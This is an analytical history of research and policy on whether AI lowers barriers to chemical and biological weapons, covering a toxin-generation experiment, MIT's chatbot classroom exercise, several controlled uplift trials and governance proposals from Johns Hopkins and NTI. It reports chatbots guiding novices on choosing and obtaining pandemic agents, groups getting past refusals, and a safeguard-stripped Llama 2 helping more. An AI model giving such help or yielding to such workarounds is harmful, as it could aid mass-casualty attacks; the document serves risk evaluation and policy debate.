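None of these made quite the same point as the experiment, which showed that a system built to invent medicines could be set to look for new poisons. The OPCW's sentence was about access to methods, the Northwestern work was about making known agents, and Lentzos's article was about biology. Still, the arms-control specialists who organised the Spiez event must have suspected something of the kind, or they would have had no reason to put the question to a drug-discovery firm. People at the firm, who had never thought about weapons, found that they could answer it in a night.

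### OpenAI as a model to follow

As a remedy, the paper recommended access controls for models that design molecules, similar to those OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it at first admitted users from a waiting list. Outside developers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which let them send requests without holding a copy of the model. The paper also praised OpenAI's content rules, its filter and its monitoring of how customers used the system.

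The firm promised to restrict its own future public models in this way. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could limit who used a model and how many molecules they could generate at once. His later slides made ten recommendations, including a waiting list "like GPT-3." Urbina thought language-model researchers were ahead of chemists in addressing misuse, because some of their newest papers spent a page and a half on it.

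The paper that people most often cite to show that the concern arose outside the AI companies borrowed a way of controlling access from one of those companies, OpenAI. OpenAI had introduced the controls to prevent abuse in general. The authors observed that discussion of AI's effects on society had covered safety, privacy, discrimination and crime but not national security. On their account, then, they did not get the idea about weapons from the AI debate.

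The borrowing still matters to the critics' case, because controls of this kind suit companies that keep their models closed and burden people who share them. Urbina favoured sharing data but worried that new NIH guidelines on sharing did not cover misuse. Von Csefalvay thought that restrictions would hinder honest scientists while determined governments ignored them. Jarvis reports that Coley suggested a compromise, which was to let people use some models freely but keep the code from anyone who might alter it. The firm would have kept more control over the software it sold under such rules, but it was also inviting restrictions on its own business.

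In 2022, after the paper had made the firm known, an organisation whose name Ekins has kept confidential asked the firm to help assess the risks of a language model, including what questions to put to it. Ekins wondered how long it would be before someone could ask a chatbot in ordinary words for a toxic molecule that was easy to make. In his 2024 slides he judged ChatGPT's chemistry too generic for that, though he expected developers to overcome the problem by training models on the right data. The request came after the experiment, so it cannot explain why Ekins and Urbina ran it.

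### Who asked, who paid and who listened

Spiez Laboratory chose the question, which is the strongest reason to consider the experiment independent. As a state institute, it has an interest in hearing about new hazards, but it sells no AI models and gains nothing if regulators neglect deepfakes or discrimination. The laboratory also approved the text, so a government body had some control over what the public learned.

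Most of the funding was American public money. The paper credits NIH grants for developing the firm's software. In his slides, Ekins says he picked VX because of a project on nerve agents and pesticides funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which the paper does not mention. The project was defensive and aimed to model how the human body breaks these substances down. Still, it complicates the story of innocent drug developers who stumbled on a danger, because the Pentagon was already paying the firm to study the agent that its software later rediscovered. By 2024 the company had received more than 20 grants worth about $21 million in total. No funder appears to have ordered the overnight run, which cost next to nothing.

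The firm had something to gain, since Ekins reports that companies, institutes and government bodies contacted him afterwards to discuss collaborations and business ideas. But he and his co-authors feared that AI-designed toxins would damage their industry's reputation and drive away investors, and a company looking for publicity would be unlikely to announce that its main product could design nerve agents.

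The expertise for this work came from drug discovery, the social study of biological weapons and Swiss arms control. Urbina and Ekins did not need access to an AI company's models, and much of the underlying technology was publicly available. The work is therefore easier to check than a warning about an unreleased chatbot, at least for people with the right training and a good reason to do so.

How the experiment came to officials' attention is unusually well documented. A Swiss workshop led to a journal article, and within weeks of publication the authors were briefing the White House, with no AI company acting as an intermediary. Any effect on rules is much harder to trace. The experiment's only American result may be the 2024 advice on computational models, which has since lapsed.

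## MIT's classroom exercise of 2023 and the trials that followed

The toxin-generation experiment needed a specialised tool and people who knew how to use it. The other fear was that a chatbot might coach a beginner. The best-known early demonstration of this took place in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who devised the exercise, had been warning about access to dangerous viruses since before ChatGPT came out.

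### Esvelt's earlier warnings

Esvelt is best known for a gene drive based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which he thought of in 2013. A gene drive makes an engineered trait spread by itself through a wild species. It might help to eradicate malaria, but it also means that one researcher could in principle alter an entire species. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, recalls that he told nobody about the idea until he was confident that it favoured defenders, since a gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by another. He concluded from cases like this that nobody should publicise an accessible threat to civilisation without a reliable plan for dealing with it.

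In December 2021 Esvelt testified before a congressional subcommittee responsible for nonproliferation. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021) told its members that any virus capable of causing another pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction. He mainly objected to publicly funded research in which scientists looked for animal viruses that could cause pandemics and planned to publish what they found. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to know which virus to use and obtain a sample. Esvelt argued that cheap synthetic DNA and detailed published methods had made it much easier to obtain one, so the world was relying on people not knowing which virus to use. He asked Congress to stop funding the search.

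His estimates of how many people could make such a virus were rough. In 2021 he started from more than two million people with doctorates and assumed that one in 20 had relevant training and that one in 20 of those were skilled enough, which gave more than 5,000. Eleven months later he instead counted doctorates in virology and related fields and got about 30,000. The sixfold difference suggests that neither number is reliable, but his argument requires only that the true number be in the thousands rather than the dozens.

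The Geneva Centre for Security Policy published the 2022 paper in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the paper, Esvelt proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the experiments that identify pandemic viruses. He also wanted universal screening of DNA orders, better protective equipment for essential workers, and lights that kill germs in indoor air. None of the paper's chapters is about AI. Esvelt mentions OpenAI's image generator in the acknowledgements only because he used it for some of the illustrations.

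Esvelt's argument about tacit knowledge, however, also applies to chatbots. He thought such knowledge was becoming less of a barrier because scientists were writing ever more detailed instructions. By his account, a typical advance from a leading laboratory took about five years to come within reach of undergraduates and 12 or 13 to come within reach of high-school students. Anyone who believed this would expect a chatbot acting as a patient, knowledgeable tutor to shorten those times.

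### An hour in a classroom

The test came seven months later. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise from an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper, with help from GPT-4.

Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and some open-source models, and had an hour to find out whether the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Those with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group then reported what it had learned and how hard it had been to get answers, and the paper is based on those reports.

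The chatbots gave relevant guidance on several stages, from choosing an agent to obtaining it. Soice and colleagues judged that much of it matched what an expert would recommend, although at least one answer left out an essential requirement. Some chatbots had safeguards and occasionally refused to help, but two groups got around the refusals and the third was never refused.

The paper conceded that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process" of reliably causing a pandemic, let alone in an hour. But it attributed this mostly to the lack of public knowledge about which viruses would work, and little to the chatbots' limits or safeguards. It concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The Geneva paper had made the same argument about a much smaller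 group of people. The first part of the conclusion rests on years of work by Esvelt and others, but the part about untrained people rests on about ten people talking to chatbots for an hour.

Publishing the exercise seems to conflict with Esvelt's rule about publicity. He and his co-authors called the risk tolerable because none of the agents that came up was likely to cause a pandemic even if someone released it. They also proposed remedies, but his rule seems to require a defence that already works.

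- They wanted outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

- They wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from the text on which they train models. A preliminary assessment suggested that leaving out less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. The models would be less useful to virologists, a price the authors considered small.

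- They wanted every company that makes DNA to screen its orders, and laboratories that do work for hire to check the samples customers send them.

The paper points out that biosecurity specialists had been asking for the third of these since 2006. The first two were aimed at AI developers and would have required time and money from them. Esvelt's group later compiled the list of papers to leave out. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for California legislators, Esvelt (2025) said that many developers had the list. He did not know whether they used it, and nobody had tested whether it worked.

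### The missing comparison

The main objection to the exercise is that it had no comparison group and so could not show uplift. No fourth group spent the hour with a search engine and without a chatbot, so nobody knows how much of the same material it would have found. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it hard to say what the chatbots contributed to the three groups. They had already heard experts lecture on deliberate pandemics, so they were better prepared than a random beginner.

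Soice and colleagues partly anticipated this. They called their work a qualitative classroom exercise and said they had not registered a plan in advance, repeated their prompts systematically or kept detailed records. They did not disguise it as a trial, though the abstract's confident language made it easy to treat it as one.

The exercise was better evidence for their claim that safeguards were unreliable, at least for the chatbots of early 2023. Testing that claim needs no comparison group, because safeguards have failed if people without special skill can get around them. Defenders of the exercise can also argue that a search engine mostly helps people who know what to look for, whereas a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term and suggest the next question. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about the result of a comparison that someone still had to run.

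In its next study, in November 2023, Esvelt's group gave 20 students and PhDs from technical fields two versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. One was the original and the other had its safeguards removed. According to Esvelt's slides, the altered version was much more helpful, although it did not get anyone past one key design step. The design was sensible for the study's purpose, which was to compare a guarded model with an unguarded one. The study bears on whether companies should release models for download, but like the classroom exercise, it does not show how much either version adds to a web search.

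### Early trials with a control group

Two studies published in January 2024 did include an internet-only group. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, ran the more elaborate one. By then its president was Jason Matheny, formerly of the congressional commission on AI. Teams of three people with mixed expertise had seven weeks and up to 80 hours each to plan a biological attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a language model, and a third had the internet and a different model.

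Specialists graded the plans and found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams without, and serious flaws in the plans of both. But with only twelve teams, four per condition, the trial could have detected only a large effect. RAND also tried some teams with other backgrounds, and the best score went to one whose members understood language models and computer security but not biology. Esvelt attributes this to their habit of thinking like attackers, though a single team's score could easily be due to chance.

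OpenAI ran the other study, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each participant worked through five research tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and the biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Esvelt fairly commented that the result showed neither that GPT-4 helped nor that the groups with and without it were equivalent.

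Esvelt's non-profit, SecureBio, accepted these findings quickly. On 2 February 2024 Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, which had asked for advice on carrying out the 2023 executive order on AI. They cited both studies and said that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". They still wanted evaluations before release, because the models were improving fast. This was a concession from Esvelt, who had co-written a paper eight months earlier that called urgently for new safeguards. He had, however, always worried more about the next models than the present ones.

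The most thorough sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, came out in December 2024. Aidan Peppin and colleagues examined the research on language models and biological design tools and found that it was at an early stage, often speculative, and weak in its methods or in how openly it reported them. The available evidence suggested that existing models posed no immediate risk. They did not dismiss the concern, but asked researchers to specify exactly how a model would contribute to an attack and then test that step.

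Peppin and several of his co-authors worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models. An influential case for doubting the danger therefore came partly from the industry accused of promoting concern about it. An AI company has reason to find the risk small if it expects costly safety rules, or large if it wants to keep smaller rivals out. The review's criticism of the evidence was sound regardless, because the classroom exercise had no control group and the two trials that had one were too small to detect a moderate effect.

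### A laboratory and 153 beginners

All of these studies assessed only written work. Sceptics had long argued that the hard part of biology is the laboratory work, and that a written plan tests very little of it. By early 2025, written tests had also become less informative because the models had started to outperform experts on them. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with others, consists of practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94 per cent of expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

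Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory. Most of them worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without an instructor, on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

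The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four participants with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and it was in the opposite direction from uplift.

The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of that group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the group without models. The gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Those with models also grew their cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times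 as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with language models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed an effect that would matter to a security official. Its results do make a very large effect unlikely for the models and beginners tested that summer.

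Most specialists had expected the beginners to do better and the models to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. On average, the respondents predicted that 27 per cent of the beginners with models would complete the central tasks, and 12 per cent of those without. Some of them lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposed running such trials about every six months, because models now beat experts on most of the written tests, so those tests are no longer enough to judge the risk. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a good written test, but it took four people more than a year, and AI companies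 released four new leading models while it was running.

### Hands or advice?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the obstacle sceptics had predicted, was only part of what stopped the beginners. Its authors came from SecureBio, the group behind the classroom exercise, and RAND, whose early trial had seemed to refute that exercise.

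They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting any practical work. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the group with language models requested the correct materials and that 12 of them went on to succeed. But many had ordered several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had begun the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was 41 per cent, about twice the rate based on all 56.

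Much of the trouble came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. That is reasonable, but the 41 per cent is an upper limit, because the 29 who chose well may have been the more capable participants, and the others might have failed at the bench too. The figure also comes from one of five tasks.

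Nine days earlier, a group of SecureBio scientists that also included Mak had made the general argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026). They say that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean very different skills. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days or weeks, but it can take years of experience to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described. They believe an attacker who copied a known agent would mostly need the easier skills, and that officials should stop relying on attackers' inexperience to protect the public.

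The laboratory trial gives them some support. Researchers had thought of growing cells as a craft that people learn from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet to guide them. Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. It cites the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual engineering-biology competition, but most of those people had teachers. The beginners in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stockroom, which an attacker would have to arrange, and about 94 per cent of them still failed to complete the central tasks.

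### The 2026 trials that found an effect

In the same month as the laboratory trial, another group reported a large and statistically significant effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked at SecureBio and at Scale AI, a firm that sells data and testing to AI developers. They gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, the beginners with models beat the experts.

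The study was smaller and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks. All the participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so comparing the beginners with them overstates how well the beginners did.

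The models often scored higher by themselves than the beginners did with their help, which changes what the 4.16 means. A person who copied out the model's answers would have done well, and the beginners lost marks by departing from them. The study shows that language models can give people expert answers they could not have found themselves. It shows much less about whether those people understood the answers or could have used them. The findings on safeguards are also discouraging, because nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

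The two trials used many of the same models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so their different results probably come mostly from the tasks rather than from the speed of progress. A model can supply the whole answer to a question on a screen, but a laboratory procedure can go wrong in dozens of places, and more information would help with only some of them. The laboratory trial's estimated range ends at 2.62 and the computer trial's begins at 2.63, but the results don't contradict each other, because the trials tested different kinds of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes from the two trials that language models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

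The age of the models explains more of the contrast with 2024. OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 and RAND's used models of about the same generation, and both groups did written tasks, where later studies found the largest gains. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's own trials of its 2025 models, with only eight to ten participants each, the models notably helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those results contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. In 2026 Anthropic reported a significant gain among biologists with doctorates who planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the evaluators considered none of the plans fully workable.

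*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. The laboratory trial found no such difference between participants with more and less experience, but it could hardly have tested the idea because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

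These studies have left the most worrying cases largely unexamined. METR points out that the laboratory trial covered only one threat, a novice doing standard procedures, and that it would be much harder to study whether AI helps expert teams design something new. Laboratory robots could also make a person's manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. Assembling DNA is routine in a professional laboratory and falls far short of making a weapon.

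Some companies have begun to test whether a new model adds to the risk from models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus with either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody did any laboratory work, though the company says it has begun laboratory trials. Such a comparison can indicate whether one more release increases the risk, but not how much more help both models give than a search engine. If every developer compared its new model with the last release, the risk could grow substantially without any one company reporting an increase.

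### From critic to evaluator

SecureBio took up AI after starting with other work. In 2022 Esvelt described the work of his laboratory and its affiliated non-profits as outbreak detection, DNA screening and the careful use of gene drives. According to the 2024 letter to the standards agency, SecureBio had enlarged its technical team because of the past year's rapid progress in AI, with an emphasis on the most advanced models. That dates the change to about 2023, the year of the classroom exercise.

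In June 2023 Esvelt and his co-authors called for third parties to test models before release, and SecureBio then began to supply such tests. By 2025 it had helped to build one of the standard tests in virology, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting results on SecureBio's tests in the documents they publish with new models. *ABC-Bench* says that "major AI firms" rely on another test, which Scale AI and SecureBio also used in their trial. Governments draw on SecureBio's expertise too. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation that the institute built with SecureBio to see whether coding agents can recreate biological design tools whose makers have withheld the details.

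An outside critic that becomes a regular evaluator gets better information but also has a reason to protect its relationship with AI companies. They decide who may test an unreleased model, so an organisation that specialises in such tests depends on their continued permission. It also needs people to keep believing that the tests matter. In both of its articles from autumn 2026, SecureBio argues that a reassuring result is less reassuring than it looks. Its reasoning is set out openly and is mostly persuasive, but SecureBio works in the field whose importance it is defending.

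The work does not seem to have softened Esvelt's criticism of the companies. In his slides of May 2025, speaking only for himself, he called current safeguards inadequate and suggested legal liability, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory safety tests with public reports. He also said that substantial uplift was likely within one to three years. The computer trial arguably met that prediction early, since its data came from models already on the market when he made the prediction. For laboratory work, the prediction is still open and runs until May 2028.

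### How independent was the MIT work?

Esvelt's concern about wide access to pandemic viruses did not come from AI, and it was in the congressional record a year before ChatGPT. His concern about chatbots dates from 2023, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had already had specialists test their models for biological risks. The classroom exercise therefore cannot show that the fear of chatbots as tutors predated the companies' interest in it. It shows that Esvelt, who already worried about access, recognised a new form of that worry as soon as he could try a chatbot.

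Esvelt conceived the exercise for a course. Nobody outside MIT seems to have asked for it, and no AI company helped choose the question. He had a stake in the remedies, however. SecureBio could expect work if outside evaluation became normal, and he had also helped found SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, although it planned to offer the service free. Soice and colleagues name no funder, and an hour in a classroom can't have cost much. A family charity, the Didier and Martine Primat Foundation, supported the series in which the Geneva paper appeared.

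The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped to pay for the later laboratory trial, as did Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. Its main result was published, and would have been more useful to a company that wanted to play down the danger than to anyone who wanted to exaggerate it.

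The exercise relied on Esvelt's own expertise in virology and biotechnology and on chatbots that anybody could use. This made the claim easy to check, and RAND had checked a version of it within eight months. Later studies are harder to repeat without a company's cooperation. For example, the models in the laboratory trial ran without their usual safety filters, which ordinary customers cannot turn off.

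Esvelt also had his own contact with officials. A House subcommittee invited him to testify in 2021 because of his work on viruses, SecureBio wrote to the standards agency in 2024, and California legislators heard from him in 2025. Only the 2021 testimony came before governments had taken up AI and biological weapons, and it was about virus hunters. The 2024 letter answered a request that resulted from the executive order on AI.

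## Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative turn to AI, 2018–2025

Esvelt reached officials largely through his own reputation. Two bigger American organisations, both with long-standing contacts in Washington, also began working on AI in 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, part of the university's school of public health in Baltimore, has worked on epidemics and biological attacks since the late 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tries to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, and had helped pay for the National Academies' 2004 report on dual-use research.

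### Fifteen remedies and one warning

The Johns Hopkins centre was studying very large disasters before it studied AI. Its *2018 Annual Report* listed "global catastrophic biological risks" among the centre's priorities, meaning sudden biological disasters that governments, international bodies and companies could not control even together. In May 2018, the centre published a study of the traits that would let a microbe cause a pandemic. It complained in *Study by Center for Health Security identifies characteristics of microorganisms* (2018) that most preparedness work still relied on a historical list of pathogens, drawn partly from old weapons programmes.

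In October 2018 the centre published a report on technologies that might reduce catastrophic biological risks. Its researchers interviewed more than 50 experts and chose 15 examples, including handheld diagnostic devices, vaccine patches, delivery drones and robots for patient care (*Center for Health Security report highlights 15 emerging technologies*, 2018). AI was not on the list, and the centre presented all 15 as remedies. Four months earlier, the National Academies committee had described how software might replace some of a biologist's expertise, so the centre was not especially early in turning to AI.

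As far as the record shows, its researchers first wrote about AI as a biological danger in the August 2020 UN paper on the life sciences and arms control. Two of the three authors, Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Nancy Connell, worked at the centre. Warmbrod and colleagues raised three concerns. People might check automated work less carefully and miss a dangerous product. Someone with millions of human genomes might learn which populations were most susceptible to an infection. And machine learning applied to protein engineering had "profound implications" for identifying toxins and substances that regulate the body, which someone could use for hostile purposes.

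The sentence on toxins came a year before the Spiez invitation led a drug-discovery firm to run its toxin-generation experiment. The ideas are close, although the sentence concerned proteins and the firm's software proposed small synthetic molecules like VX. The sentence was a passing remark, and the 2020 paper gave AI no more attention than nanotechnology. Its table of possible implications listed "mind control" under the combination of AI and neuroscience, which suggests how speculative the exercise was.

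The centre does not seem to have followed up its 2020 paper for three years. Its web page on AI and biotechnology, *AIxBio*, omits that paper, and the earliest entry is from 8 November 2023. That day the centre's director, Tom Inglesby, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in health care. *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, his published testimony, covers AI's benefits for patients as well as its dangers. President Biden had signed the executive order on AI nine days earlier.

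### NTI's interviews

NTI published its first big report on the subject in October 2023, the same month as the order, but had done the research before then. For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biology, biotechnology and the governance of new technology, and held an online workshop in August to discuss the preliminary findings. They did not try to get the experts to agree, and the recommendations are the authors' own.

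The experts NTI interviewed disagreed most about how much the tools would help an attacker. Several thought a chatbot could quickly bring a newcomer to the level of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Others doubted that it would help much more than a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. They identified this question before anyone had published a controlled comparison, and the trials of 2024 to 2026 tried to settle it.

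They also disagreed about design tools. Some expected AI to produce biological designs unlike anything in nature within five years. Others expected slow progress, because scientists have plenty of data on protein structures but much less on what a given sequence does in a living thing. Users of the best protein-design tools reported that, for the most successful tasks, 20 to 50 per cent of their designs worked. Nobody knew whether or when a tool could reliably design a pathogen, which is far more complicated than a protein.

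Carter and colleagues found broad agreement among the many people they consulted that the tools would let a wider range of people engineer biology and would therefore carry some risk. They took their framework for explaining that risk from Sandbrink, adapting a diagram of his two fears from his paper of that June.

NTI's main proposal was an international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers from companies and universities would meet biosecurity experts from governments and civil society. Members would agree on good practice, share resources and watch for new dangers. NTI later set up such a body, the AIxBio Global Forum. Carter and colleagues also wanted developers to adopt existing safeguards widely and governments to require DNA screening by law.

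They argued that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI, and suggested that governments might write policy with outside AI experts or give formal powers to non-governmental bodies that were developing safeguards. Their point about speed is fair, but this advice would worry anyone concerned about regulatory capture, because many people with the relevant expertise work for the companies the rules would cover.

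### Fifty-one people at a hotel

On 29 November 2023, the Johns Hopkins centre held a five-hour meeting at the Hotel Washington, near the White House. Remarks were not for attribution, but the centre published the agenda and the names of all 51 participants in *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023). Their affiliations were as follows.

| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| US government | 19 |
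| AI and technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 9 |
| Johns Hopkins University | 8 |
| British government | 4 |
| Other research institutes, universities and firms | 11 |

Officials outnumbered company staff by more than two to one, and ten of the Americans worked at the White House. But at least one of the outside experts had a link to the companies through Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with Anthropic on testing models that year. Another outside expert was Anjali Gopal, then listed under MIT, who signed SecureBio's letter to the standards agency two months later. Four came from RAND, which was about to publish its own trial of chatbots.

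The AI order was already a month old, so the meeting could not have influenced it. The centre took the order as its starting point and asked what legal requirements the country needed "beyond" it. One agenda item was how the government should conduct the tests of AI models that the order called for. Most of the day was about further measures, including limits on training data, export controls, liability and what to do with a model that failed its tests.

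Afterwards the centre drew four conclusions, which it presented as its own views and not as a consensus:

- Federal agencies should give priority to biological threats that could start a pandemic.
- The government should not allow the release of a highly capable model until independent evaluators have tested it for such risks and the developer has reduced any they find. Developers should also have to report incidents and submit to audits.
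- Developers, officials and biosecurity experts need a regular way to exchange sensitive information.
- Congress should set a legal standard of care and make developers liable if they fall below it, with some protection for those that meet it.

Companies would have liked the centre's suggestion that a federal liability law could override conflicting state laws and ordinary lawsuits, because it would have made their legal position more predictable. But the centre also raised the possibility of strict liability for catastrophes, under which a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. A legal power to stop releases would have burdened companies more than anything in the AI order. The advice therefore does not look like a list of what companies wanted, though outsiders cannot tell which parts came from whom.

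The centre admitted that the danger was still "nascent" and that it was unclear how much general-purpose models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons, but it argued for acting early. The participants hardly discussed biological design tools, which would soon become the centre's main subject.

In December the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) called for a public-private forum, mandatory rules and a liability framework. It then took the proposal for a forum to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had modelled on its earlier AI commission. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, told the commission that the need for such a body was one of the strongest lessons of the November meeting. The centre submitted the response jointly with NTI, the Federation of American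 Scientists and an institute at Texas A&M University. Companies had helped to discuss the idea, and the response mentioned their part in the meeting, but the four organisations submitting it were all non-profit or academic. The commission had already proposed a consortium of its own.

### What should a test look for?

The centre's main technical contribution was to narrow the question evaluators ask. In a June 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues objected to tests of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". They thought the phrase was ambiguous, left out accidents and made little sense for a model that works with DNA sequences instead of words. They proposed asking whether a model makes a large-scale disaster more likely, whatever the user intends.

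The centre's top two concerns were that AI could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and that it could make it easier to create new or altered pathogens that could start a pandemic among people, animals or plants. It was less concerned about a model that helped someone plan an attack with a poison that does not spread. Hopkins and colleagues made the same point to the biotechnology commission, and encouraged AI companies to look beyond agents that do not pass from person to person.

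This approach came from the dual-use rules. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that their work on dual-use research of concern (DURC) had taught them to define which risks should trigger oversight before the work goes ahead. Pannu and colleagues also listed the barriers that the National Academies' committee had identified in its 2018 study, and matched each with the AI developments that might lower it. In May 2025 a journal published a version of the preprint under a new title, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which clearly echoes the DURC policies. The researchers' own account of where their method came from is better evidence of borrowing than the general resemblance between AI testing and dual-use review.

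Pannu and colleagues' list of barriers is less useful as evidence of danger, because it includes abilities that AI systems might have "now or in the future" and they did not test any model against it. They acknowledged that two small studies had found no significant benefit from chatbots for planning an attack, but argued that the studies were too limited to predict what later models could do. They also pointed out that nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a biological model.

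Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, turned the idea into a proposal for legislation. The article appeared in *Science* that August. It covers "biological models", a somewhat wider class than design tools, since it includes models that only make predictions. A federal agency would have the power to evaluate a few of them before release and restrict those that failed. A model would qualify in one of two ways:

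- Its developer had trained it on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer had used less computing power but especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data connecting a virus's genes with its ability to spread.

The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. The AI order used the same threshold for general-purpose models but one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Probably no biological model reached 10²⁶ in 2024, so at first most of the models covered would have come under the rule on sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect their tests to show substantial risk from existing models.

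They gave an example of why voluntary measures might fail. The academic developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, then released the model for anyone to download. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on a family of viruses that infect humans. That family was harmless, but the case showed how easily someone could undo the precaution. Three of the article's ten authors had helped to create Evo.

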